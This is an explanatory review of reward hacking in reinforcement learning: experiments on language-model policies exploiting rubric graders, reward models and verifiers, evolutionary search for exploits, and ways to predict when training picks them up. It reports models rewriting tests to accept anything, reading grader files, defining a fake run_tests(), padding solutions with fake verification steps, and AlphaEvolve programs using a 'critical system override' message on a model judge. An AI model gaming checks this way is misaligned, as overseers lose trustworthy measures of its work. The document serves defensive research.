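*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces another signal for graders that score answers against a written rubric. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This difference, the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Under a weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking in mid-training and often widened again, at about the time that scores from a panel of stronger judges stopped improving. The training reward kept rising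 to the end. In three runs with policies of different sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. The gap shows when learning has stalled, but someone still has to identify the exploit the policy is using.

### Language models on a fixed flawed reward

Recent experiments with language models partly support the view, and they disagree about what a larger policy changes.

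The same rubric study trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader. The researchers took the rubric criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three judges on the panel rejected. This share began near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel rated the larger policies' answers higher, but those policies exploited the grader about as much as the smaller ones did.

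For this flaw, then, the 7-billion-parameter policy's behavior was a good predictor of the 32-billion one's. That may be because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, made errors often. On answers from the untrained 7-billion model, it wrongly credited about one criterion in ten, so a policy of any size would have encountered these errors within its first batches. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' highway exploit required a strategy that small networks never adopted.

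Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed judge. Story quality peaked near step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, then declined for both. A designer who tested the reward with the smaller policy and then used the same number of steps for the larger one would have trained the larger one for far too long. The earlier peak would fit Gao and colleagues' result if the larger policy moves further from its starting point at each step, since both policies could then peak at the same distance.

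Thaman's benchmark compares finished models without training them on a common reward, so it bears on the different question of whether heavy reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to exploit an unfamiliar grader. It gives agents multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged files. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the right answers, and fixed rules search the agent's command log for shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or faking an intermediate result. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and agreed with the rules on 94%.

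The central comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3, exploit rate | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log searches | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% |
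| File reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) | 13.9% (10.0–18.5%) |

V3's rates by family can't come from simple counts. Each model attempted ten instances per family, so even if all six steps of each instance counted, one exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. The rates probably come from some form of averaging, and they show only that V3's exploits were very rare. The overall gap is too large for this to explain.

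The cause of the gap is less certain. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The gap went in the same direction at the three other developers in the study. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. But those models differ in many more ways than the DeepSeek pair.

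If the pattern holds, a developer who wants a strong policy for the top of a ladder should choose one already trained with extensive reinforcement learning. A model with the same size and pretraining but less reinforcement learning might find far fewer exploits.

### When a clean ladder misleads

The most serious objection is that a ladder shows nothing about what happens above its top rung. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies had a sharp threshold, and on a ladder that stopped below it, true reward would have risen at every rung. Such a result could be worse than no test, since the designer would start the target run with more confidence and perhaps less monitoring.

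The same can happen with training time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a language-model judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. Two of the combinations tested, a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset and a bias towards a certain format on another, produced no hacking. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was rare on those datasets and that the policy needed many more steps to discover it. The judge would have looked sound to anyone who didn't know about the planted biases.

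Before trusting a ladder of policies that has found no exploits, a designer can test it by planting a known exploit in a copy of the reward and checking whether any of the policies finds it. If the strongest policy misses a planted exploit that occurs in one output in 10,000, its failure to find natural exploits is little evidence that equally rare ones don't exist. Finding the planted exploit shows that the ladder can find similar exploits, but not that it can find exploits requiring a skill that none of its policies has.

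Small, simple test tasks may also understate the problem. Thaman built a set of them that can be linked into chains, where each task needs the previous one's result. At a chain length of five, models exploited 2.3% of these chains, compared with 8.1% of chains built from full-sized tasks. The trend with length was similar in both, so simpler tasks may show the right trend but not the right rate.

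Another difficulty is that policies can't be ranked on a single scale of capability. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest rates of task success, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. R1-Zero succeeded only slightly more often than V3 but exploited more than twenty times as often. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain these differences. A developer who built a ladder of models ranked by task success would have put Claude Opus 4.5 at the top and found no exploits there.

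Another way to make the policy more capable is to let it reason before answering. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models that do this with models that don't, training both on a reward with a known loophole. The researchers measured exploitation by how often the word "absolutely" appeared in the outputs over 100 training steps. The reasoning models exploited the reward sooner, but both kinds ended near the maximum. With ordinary reward models, the reasoning models used fewer bullet lists but wrote more "engagement bait", text meant to keep the user talking.

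Finally, a larger model may hack later, or not at all, because it can do the task. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cheated, but the 7-billion-parameter version learned to solve the puzzle instead. In the models that cheated, the cheating began when the true reward plateaued or fell, which is consistent with GRPO reinforcing an exploit more strongly when honest attempts fail. A ladder of models tested on easy tasks can therefore show hacking only in the weaker models, which a designer might take as evidence that strong policies are safe with this reward.

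That reading would be a mistake if the target run includes harder tasks. Thaman also ran a harder version of each task, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models exploited more often. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be statistically reliable on its own, but increases in all 13 models are unlikely to be chance. Designers should therefore make the tasks harder as the policy becomes more capable, so that it still fails on a good share of them at every level of capability.

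A different starting point can also reverse which model cheats more. After Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the worked examples that contained a little cheating, it cheated in 96% of its attempts, compared with 61% for the 3-billion model, which had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone. The 3-billion model always changed the puzzle, usually replacing the target number with one its expression could reach, while the 7-billion model almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. A designer who saw only the smaller model's exploit and locked the file containing the puzzle would therefore have left the test file open to the larger model.

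## The case for searching for many different exploits

In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, the smaller and larger models used different exploits. A designer would want to know about both before the target run, but a stronger attacker may not find both. An optimizer moves towards whatever scores highest, so running it again or for longer tends to produce the same exploit. The target run may start from a different policy or use a different recipe, and may then settle on an exploit the attacker never reported. On this view, a good stress test finds many different ways to earn undeserved reward, even if most score below the best one. There are often several to find. The auditors of command-line tasks recorded about ten hacks for every vulnerable task, though some of those probably repeat the same trick.

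### Twenty training runs, two shots

Electronic Arts met this problem while testing its ice hockey game NHL 26. The game controls the goalie, and human playtesters look for exploits, meaning ways to score too easily. They have to look again whenever developers change the goalie. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes giving part of this work to reinforcement learning. An agent controls one forward against the goalie, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It earns reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rates as good chances.

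The first 20 agents differed only in their random seed. Eleven settled on a backhand shot from the right of the net and nine on a snapshot from the left. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. After all 20, a playtester would have known of two exploits and would have had to fix the goalie before finding a third.

Their method, RAID, changes the reward instead of the goalie. It trains an agent until the agent scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving for 50,000 steps. It then lets the agent score 100 goals and records the strategy z, which consists of the average shot position and the most common type of shot. The next agent starts from scratch with the reward

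r_i(z) = r(z) if z is unlike every recorded strategy, and 0 otherwise.

Two strategies count as alike if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other. Within ten rounds, which took 14 hours, RAID found both earlier shots and eight others. The researchers showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand.

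RAID can't tell an exploit from a shot the developers would allow, so a person still has to review the list. The comparison also only partly supports searching for many exploits. If 20 training runs all end on two shots, a twenty-first run with the same set-up probably will too, and a designer who cares only about that run needs to fix only those two. A game developer needs the other eight because thousands of players will each look for their own way to score. They also matter to a reward designer if the repairs block the first two, or if the target policy starts somewhere else.

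### From evolutionary search to MAP-Elites

RAID trains a new agent for every strategy. Evolutionary search can look for many strategies at once, and it needs only a score, so it also works on a verifier that has no gradient. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, copies the better ones with alterations called mutations, and repeats.

Ordinary evolutionary search also tends to converge on one answer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how this happens with exploits. If one hack has an inflated score, the search keeps selecting it as a parent, and its descendants take over the population. The paper's system uses a second agent to inspect each candidate and bars hacks from becoming parents. That makes sense when the goal is good algorithms, but in a stress test it would remove the exploits the designer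 is looking for.

Novelty search ignores the score. The user chooses a behaviour to measure, such as where in a maze a robot ends up, and the search favours candidates whose behaviour is far from any already found (*Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, 2024). This can solve problems on which score-driven search gets stuck, because reaching a good solution may require going through poor ones. It works badly when the range of possible behaviours is very large, since most new behaviours are then useless.

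MAP-Elites combines the two. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the algorithm in these steps:

1. Choose a score and a few behaviour descriptors, which are measurements of how a candidate behaves. Divide each descriptor's range into intervals, so that together they form a grid.
2. Generate some random candidates, then score and measure each one. Put it in the cell that matches its measurements, and if two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
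3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate a copy of its occupant.
4. Score and measure the copy. Put it in its cell if that cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out.

In MAP-Elites, candidates compete only with others in the same cell, so an exploit that earns 0.9 can't displace one that earns 0.4 by different means. Weak candidates also survive long enough to become the parents of strong ones. For that reason, MAP-Elites often found a better single solution than ordinary search in experiments that Mouret and Clune called preliminary.

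### Searching a grader with a grid

To test a grader, the designer uses the proxy reward as the score and chooses descriptors that record how each candidate obtained it. The designer also needs to check whether each candidate meets the true objective, because the grid would otherwise fill with legitimate solutions.

In the grid-colouring task, two descriptors could be which files an attempt changes and how often its function returns the same value on unseen inputs. The function that hardcodes the visible examples would then occupy a different cell from an attempt that earned the same 3.5 points by editing the tests, so the search would keep both. It would also keep an attempt that earned only 0.5 for compiling, if its cell were empty, and mutating that attempt might lead to a third exploit.

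Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, applied MAP-Elites to reward models that score each step of a solution. They started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and edited them so that the final answer became wrong. The severity of an edit is

S(edited solution) − S(original solution),

where S is the reward model's overall score between 0 and 1. An edit counts as an exploit only if this is above zero and a program confirms that the answer changed from right to wrong. The grid had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit in five sizes. The kinds included adding steps that pretend to verify the answer, repeating the wrong answer, and dressing up a wrong conclusion in authoritative mathematical language.

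On one reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, padding a solution with fake verification steps produced 44 exploits, and the worst raised the score by 0.294. These occurred when the overall score was the average over all steps. When it was the score of the worst step, the search found one exploit. If a solution has k steps with average score r and the edit appends m steps with average score u, the average changes by

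m/(k + m) · (u − r).

When the score is the mean across steps, adding six steps that score 0.95 to four that average 0.70 raises it by 0.15. Adding steps can't raise the minimum step score, but rewriting the worst step can. A second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, had the same weakness, but no edit raised its score by more than 0.005.

Shihab and Afrin then trained the Qwen model on the exploits they had found. In their main comparison, the exploit rate fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the worst exploit shrank from 0.333 to about 0.2. They credit the improvement to training on attacks at all, rather than to the variety of attacks in the grid. That would make sense if most of the exploits came from one mechanism, because variety can help only when there are several flaws to repair.

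### Choosing descriptors without knowing the exploits

If the cells of a search grid are a list of known tricks, the search will find only known tricks. Shihab and Afrin say that new kinds of edit may fall outside their grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make chat models misbehave, reports the same limitation, since its users fix the categories before the search begins.

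Designers can avoid this by measuring what happens when a candidate runs, without listing strategies in advance. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer memory. Its two descriptors are the share of the memory that a program touches and the program's length multiplied by how long it survives. For a verifier, similar measurements would be the files an attempt reads and writes, its running time, and the number of tests that ran. For a reward model, they could be the length of a response and how much of it repeats. The most useful measurements are probably those that barely vary among honest solutions, because then an exploit is likely to land in an unusual cell.

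Even a sensible descriptor can miss strategies. The first version of RAID recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so when the agent learned to score without shooting, RAID did not record how. The researchers had to define the position differently for such goals. One later agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. RAID recorded the average position, and about a third of the agent's goals fell outside the 2-metre circle around it, so later agents could still earn reward for those shots.

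Searching with coarse descriptors can also produce variety in behavior they don't measure. RAID's descriptors cover only the moment of the shot, but the agents also took different routes to the net, because a backhand and a snapshot from nearly the same spot require different approaches.

### Evolution's record of finding loopholes

Researchers had seen evolutionary search find loopholes long before anyone proposed using it to test rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions. In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over land, scoring them by average speed. Some grew tall and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. When he evolved swimmers, some twitched small body parts to exploit errors in how the simulator calculated motion.

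Other accounts involve automated software tests. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked that the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One candidate program deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

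Fixing one exploit often led to another. The researcher Krcah rewarded creatures for how high their centre of gravity rose, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height of whichever block had started lowest. The search produced a pole-like creature with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air, scoring almost ten times better than creatures that actually jumped. In a search for stable arrangements of carbon atoms, the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, and the next result broke a different physical law.

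Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolutionary search finds exploits. It does show that one flaw can hide another. In both Krcah's case and the physicists', a designer who ran one search, fixed the flaw it found and stopped would have left a second flaw in place.

### Program search guided by language models

The mutations in the accounts above were mostly random, but AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write them. It keeps a population of programs, prompts the model with some of the best to get improved versions, and scores those with a user-supplied evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator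 instead of solving the problem.

In one problem, the system had to propose a function, and the evaluator scored it by numerical integration, which estimates an area from a limited number of points. The search always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and earned an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only functions made of fixed-width steps.

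In another example, the evaluator contained a language model. Programs played a guessing game in which they had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap model that knew it but had been told not to reveal it. The search found questions that made the model mention the function in its answer, and the best programs then competed on how fast they could do this. The researchers then limited the model's answers to "yes" and "no".

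In a logic puzzle, programs questioned three guards, each played by a cheap model, to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The next versions told the guards to answer as truth-tellers or claimed there had been a system error. The last version announced a "critical system override" and earned the full $110.

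Other groups report similar problems. A user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The developers had given users an agent that checked each evaluator for known weaknesses before the search. The agent caught common problems, but hacks still emerged often during the search. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that choose what a language model should keep in a limited memory. The search exploited the evaluator's failure to check that programs stayed within the limit. After the researchers added that check, a longer run produced a second hack by changing code that the search was supposed to leave alone.

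A search for good solutions may pass over a loophole that a search for exploits would use. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which 120 of 131 failed evaluations showed the model where the evaluator's file was, but no program used this information. In two runs, programs failed on purpose so that the error message would carry their own calculations back to the model, but neither run obtained hidden test data. A designer who uses a search for good solutions as a stress test should therefore ask the language model to look for exploits.

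### Variants, mutations and policies

Critics of this approach doubt that the number of exploits in an archive means much. The 44 exploits of the averaged reward model all came from padding, and one change to how the scores were combined removed nearly all of them. A cell may also hold only one of two quite different exploits that share its measurements. Finer cells would separate them but also add more variants of the same exploit. A better count would group exploits by the repair that stops them. The designer can apply a repair, rerun all the saved exploits, and see which still earn reward. This count depends on the repairs available, but it is closer to the number of flaws.

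Evolution and training also explore differently. MAP-Elites can keep a low-scoring candidate for hundreds of rounds and build on it, so it may reach exploits by a path that on-policy training would have abandoned at the first step. RAID resembles training more closely because its agents learn only from reward, but its later agents, unlike the target policy, train on a reward that leaves out the best strategies.

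Despite this difference, a policy in training could still find some of the exploits that evolution finds. Each change in how AlphaEvolve questioned the guards earned a little more than the one before, from $83 up to $110, and a policy could follow such a path one update at a time. An archive that also recorded each exploit's ancestors and their scores would let a designer see which exploits have a path like this. Exploits that appear only after several steps with no gain in reward are less likely to arise in training.

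### Estimating what the search has missed

MAP-Elites leaves a cell empty either because no candidate could belong there or because the search failed to produce one, and the grid doesn't show which. The share of cells that designers have searched and repaired is also a poor guide to the worst exploit left, as Shihab and Afrin showed with an artificial grid of 576 cells. They assigned each cell a severity, with the worst set to 1, and repaired every cell that the search visited.

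| Share of cells repaired | Worst exploit remaining |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

The share of repaired cells alone cannot guarantee anything about the worst remaining exploit, because the one missed cell may be the worst. A guarantee needs a measure of distance between attacks. If every possible attack lies within distance r of one that the designer has checked, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no checked attack has severity above ε, then no attack has severity above ε + L·r. For written text, nobody knows how to find a useful L or r.

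Designers could estimate how many exploits they have missed from the overlap between separate searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one attacker finds 10 exploits and another finds 12, with 6 in common. The first attacker found half of the second's exploits, which suggests that it found about half of all exploits. The total would then be about 20, of which the two together have found 16.

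This estimate assumes that the attackers search independently and that every exploit is equally easy to find. In practice, both will find the easy ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing because the samples aren't independent and because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. It is also hard to tell whether two reward exploits come from the same flaw, as with the 44 padding edits.

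Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, is more optimistic. He treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses the rare species in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen. Let n be the number of attempts, f₁ the number of species seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Then

chance that the next attempt shows a new species ≈ f₁/n

number of unseen species ≈ f₁²/(2·f₂).

Suppose 5,000 attempts produce 12 different exploits, of which five appear once and two appear twice. The chance that the next attempt shows a new exploit is about one in 1,000, and about six exploits remain unseen. If the search finds no exploits, the designer can count every kind of behaviour instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of seeing a new kind is then an upper limit on the chance of an error, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour. For a reward, this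 works only if the descriptors used to classify behaviour place exploits and honest outputs in different groups.

Böhme tested such estimates by fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose its inputs partly by what had worked before. But the fuzzer automatically sorted inputs by the path each took through the program, so nobody had to judge whether two were the same. Attacks on a reward rarely come with such a clear label. RAID also stops rewarding each strategy once it has recorded it, which removes most of the repeats that the formulas need. The RAID paper therefore had to rely on how often new agents failed to find a new strategy. In a run of 30 agents, the first ten all found one, but only three of the last eleven did. A second run with another seed found some strategies that the first had missed.

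All these estimates describe the attacker's search, so they leave out unseen exploits that the attacker could never write. They also assume that the chance of each exploit stays fixed, which is reasonable for bugs in a program but not for exploits in on-policy training.

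## The case for judging exploits by whether training would reach them

In on-policy training, the chance that the policy produces a given exploit changes with every update, and some researchers think a stress test should focus on that change. They think hacking depends on the dynamics of training as much as on the grader, so an exploit matters more the sooner training would find and reinforce it. A designer who agreed would first repair the exploits that the target run could pick up in its first few hundred steps. The designer might never repair one that the run would need a hundred thousand steps to reach, since every repair risks rejecting honest solutions.

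### How training amplifies an exploit

Training reinforces an exploit only when the policy sometimes produces it, outputs that use it score above their group's average, and the honest task does not already supply a stronger learning signal.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how the last two interact. If the reward is pass or fail and a share q of the group passes, each passing output gets a normalized score, or advantage, of

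√((1 − q)/q).

In the grid-problem batch, the exploit got +3.9 when q, the fraction of outputs that passed, was 1/16, and +0.9 when q was 9/16. If every output passes, they all get zero.

Some graders accept an exploit only part of the time. If a language-model judge accepts it with probability f, its average advantage is

(f − q)/√(q(1 − q)),

which is positive only if f is greater than q. Suppose the judge accepts a stock phrase 30% of the time. In groups where 5% of outputs pass, the phrase gets +1.1 on average and spreads. In groups where half pass, it gets −0.4 and dies out.

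Once an exploit starts to spread, it speeds up its own growth. In a group of sixteen with k exploits and no honest solutions, the exploits' advantages add up to √(k(16 − k)). This sum is 3.9 for one exploit, 6.9 for four, 8 for eight and 0 for sixteen, so the exploit spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when every solution is an exploit.

Suppose, as a rough model, that the odds of an exploit double every four steps. An exploit that starts at 1% of outputs then reaches half of them in about 27 steps, and one that starts at 0.001% takes about 66, only 40 more steps for an exploit a thousand times rarer. This is the best argument that training also reaches rare exploits, just later, but it assumes that the policy samples the exploit at every step. With 256 outputs per step, an exploit at 0.001% first appears after 390 steps on average, and meanwhile every update changes the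 policy in other ways.

### Planted words in a small model

In May 2026, Prime Intellect tested how much rarity matters. Its researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded stories that contained a particular word the prompt never mentioned. They trained a separate copy of the model for each word, for 100 steps of 128 outputs each. The last column of the table shows the rough model above applied to their results.

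| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it | Steps per doubling of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 3.1 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 3.0 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5.7 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5.4 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | About 11 |

"Forgotten" and "Midnight" spread at the same pace, as the rough model predicts. The three rarer words took longer than their starting rates alone would explain. The researchers attribute this to an early search phase, when the word rarely appears. "Tuesday" also fits badly in a forest story, so the model had to write different stories to include it. For instance, "iron" became 20 percentage points more common, and "crystal" became rarer. Training on "copper" changed the other words very little.

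The post concludes from these results that "Rare hacks aren't impossible, just slow," but the evidence covers a narrow range. All six starting rates match whole counts out of 640 outputs, including one for "Tuesday", two for "copper" and three for "ocean". If that is how the researchers measured them, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the counts are too small to establish which of the three words was rarest. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploits much rarer than one in 640, since a run of 12,800 outputs would have only about a 12% chance of containing a one-in-100,000 exploit.

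This is also a company blog post, and it launches a programme of free credits on the company's own training service. Its exploits are planted single words, which a program can detect without error and the model can write without any skill. Overwriting a test file, by contrast, takes several correct steps in a row, so a policy might often produce the first steps but almost never the whole exploit.

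### Competition from the honest task

The same researchers studied competition by giving the model short writing tasks with checkable constraints, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward was a weighted average of the honest score and a hidden reward for the word "silver". They varied how hard the honest score was to earn and kept the hidden reward fixed.

| How the honest score worked | What the honest score did | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
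|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the honest score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect therefore recommends tasks of moderate difficulty. But "silver" reached half of the outputs under all five conditions, so moderate difficulty only delayed the exploit. The post gives one figure per condition, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between 58 and 77 is chance.

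The post also reports that a 3-billion-parameter model was slower to hack than a smaller one, and attributes this to the larger model's greater capacity to improve on the honest task. Without a system prompt, "silver" took over at nearly the same time in both, at step 64 in the smaller model and step 66 in the larger one. With a prompt that told the models not to write about metals, it took over sooner, at steps 41 and 53. The models differed clearly only with a prompt that allowed them to optimize for any scoring pattern. The smaller model then hacked at step 51, and the larger one did not hack within 100 steps.

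Later experiments contradict the claim that easy tasks encourage hacking. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. They ran matched pairs of runs, one on problems the model initially solved about 17% of the time and one on problems it solved about 76% of the time. In 7 of 12 pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems only. None ever took hold on the easy ones. The judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so by the formula above an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. (The two sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

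The results probably differ because the exploits were rewarded differently. The word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the honest score, so once every output solved the task, rewards differed only by the bonus. In Lyu's experiments, an exploit earned the same reward as a correct answer, so it had no advantage where correct answers were common. Programmatic verifiers mostly work like Lyu's judges. A reward model that favours a confident tone works more like the "silver" reward, so easier tasks probably would not protect it.

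The size of a bonus doesn't determine when training finds it, either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave every planted bias the same bonus, but the six that led to hacking did so anywhere between step 68 and step 478. On an instruction-following dataset, a bias towards certain words took hold at step 116, one towards a certain format at step 301 and one towards self-praise at step 478. The paper compares these steps with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, which is the odds that a successful output shows the favoured feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. The ratios were 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, so training found a feature sooner the more strongly it was associated with good answers. Even without the bonus, ordinary learning would spread a feature that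 tends to come with good answers. Six runs are a small sample, but a designer could compute this ratio from a pilot run before any hacking appears.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

If training must both sample an exploit and reward it, a designer can estimate each factor before the target run and multiply them. Lyu and colleagues call the product exposure:

exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of outputs per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that contain the exploit, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 outputs per step, an exploit in 4% of outputs that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One in 1% of outputs that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about two, so the researchers would expect training to reach the first one sooner, although the judge is weaker against the second.

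The researchers tested this with fourteen known tricks, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 outputs contained any of these tricks, so they first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated the shares over three versions so that every trick appeared at every level.

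An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 runs that started from these policies. To count, its share of outputs had to rise by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row, a looser criterion than reaching half of all outputs. In all 12 runs, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The exploit with the highest judge error rate was first in only 6 of the 12, and the policy's most frequent exploit was first in 2. This is direct evidence against ranking exploits by how badly they fool the grader.

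The planted tricks had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, making it unlike any real training set. So the researchers did six more runs, each with only two tricks that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different exploits, and recorded their predictions in advance. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would emerge and the range of steps in which it would appear.

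In four other runs, they blocked one trick by rule and predicted which of the others would come first. They were right three times. In the fourth run, the predicted exploit never spread because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all outputs, so its average advantage was only about +0.1. Using the formula with f − q would have avoided this error, and the formula also explains why high exposure did no harm on easy problems.

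The tests covered fourteen exploits that the researchers already knew, in one small policy. Ranking exploits by exposure requires someone to list them first.

### Simulating the target run

Deng and colleagues try to predict when a known exploit will take over, and argue that its starting rate isn't enough to tell. One policy they trained hacked more often than another before training, but took longer to reach onset, the step at which half of outputs hack. The same starting policy can also reach onset at different steps under different training recipes.

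They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, with 33 recipes, two sizes of Qwen3 model (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and more than 19 million outputs. This took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The loophole in most of the runs is that the prompt says a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function, so a policy can define its own version that passes anything. The other loophole is the one from the grid problem, where passing the visible examples earns full reward.

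Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't contain a language model. For each prompt it stores three probabilities, for a correct output, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it picks the prompts that the recipe would use and draws outputs at random from these probabilities. It then updates every prompt with

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t).

S_t is the table of probabilities at step t, and B_t is the batch of outputs just drawn. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∝ means rescaling so that each prompt's three probabilities add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens a prompt's existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the advantages of the outputs in the batch and on learned numbers that describe how strongly each prompt influences the others, so a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on problems outside the batch.

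The working version applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, a prompt might start with 10% correct outputs, 1% hacks and 89% other outputs. An update that adds 1 to the log-odds of hacks over other outputs raises hacks to 2.7%. Two more such updates raise them to 6.9% and then 17%.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion model, all using one recipe. They then predicted the onset for the 4-billion model under eight recipes, which varied the problem order, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. They simulated each recipe 100 times and ran it ten times for real. For comparison, they used five of the real runs to predict the other five.

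| Measure, over eight recipes | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss at the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onset | 0.85 | 0.67 |

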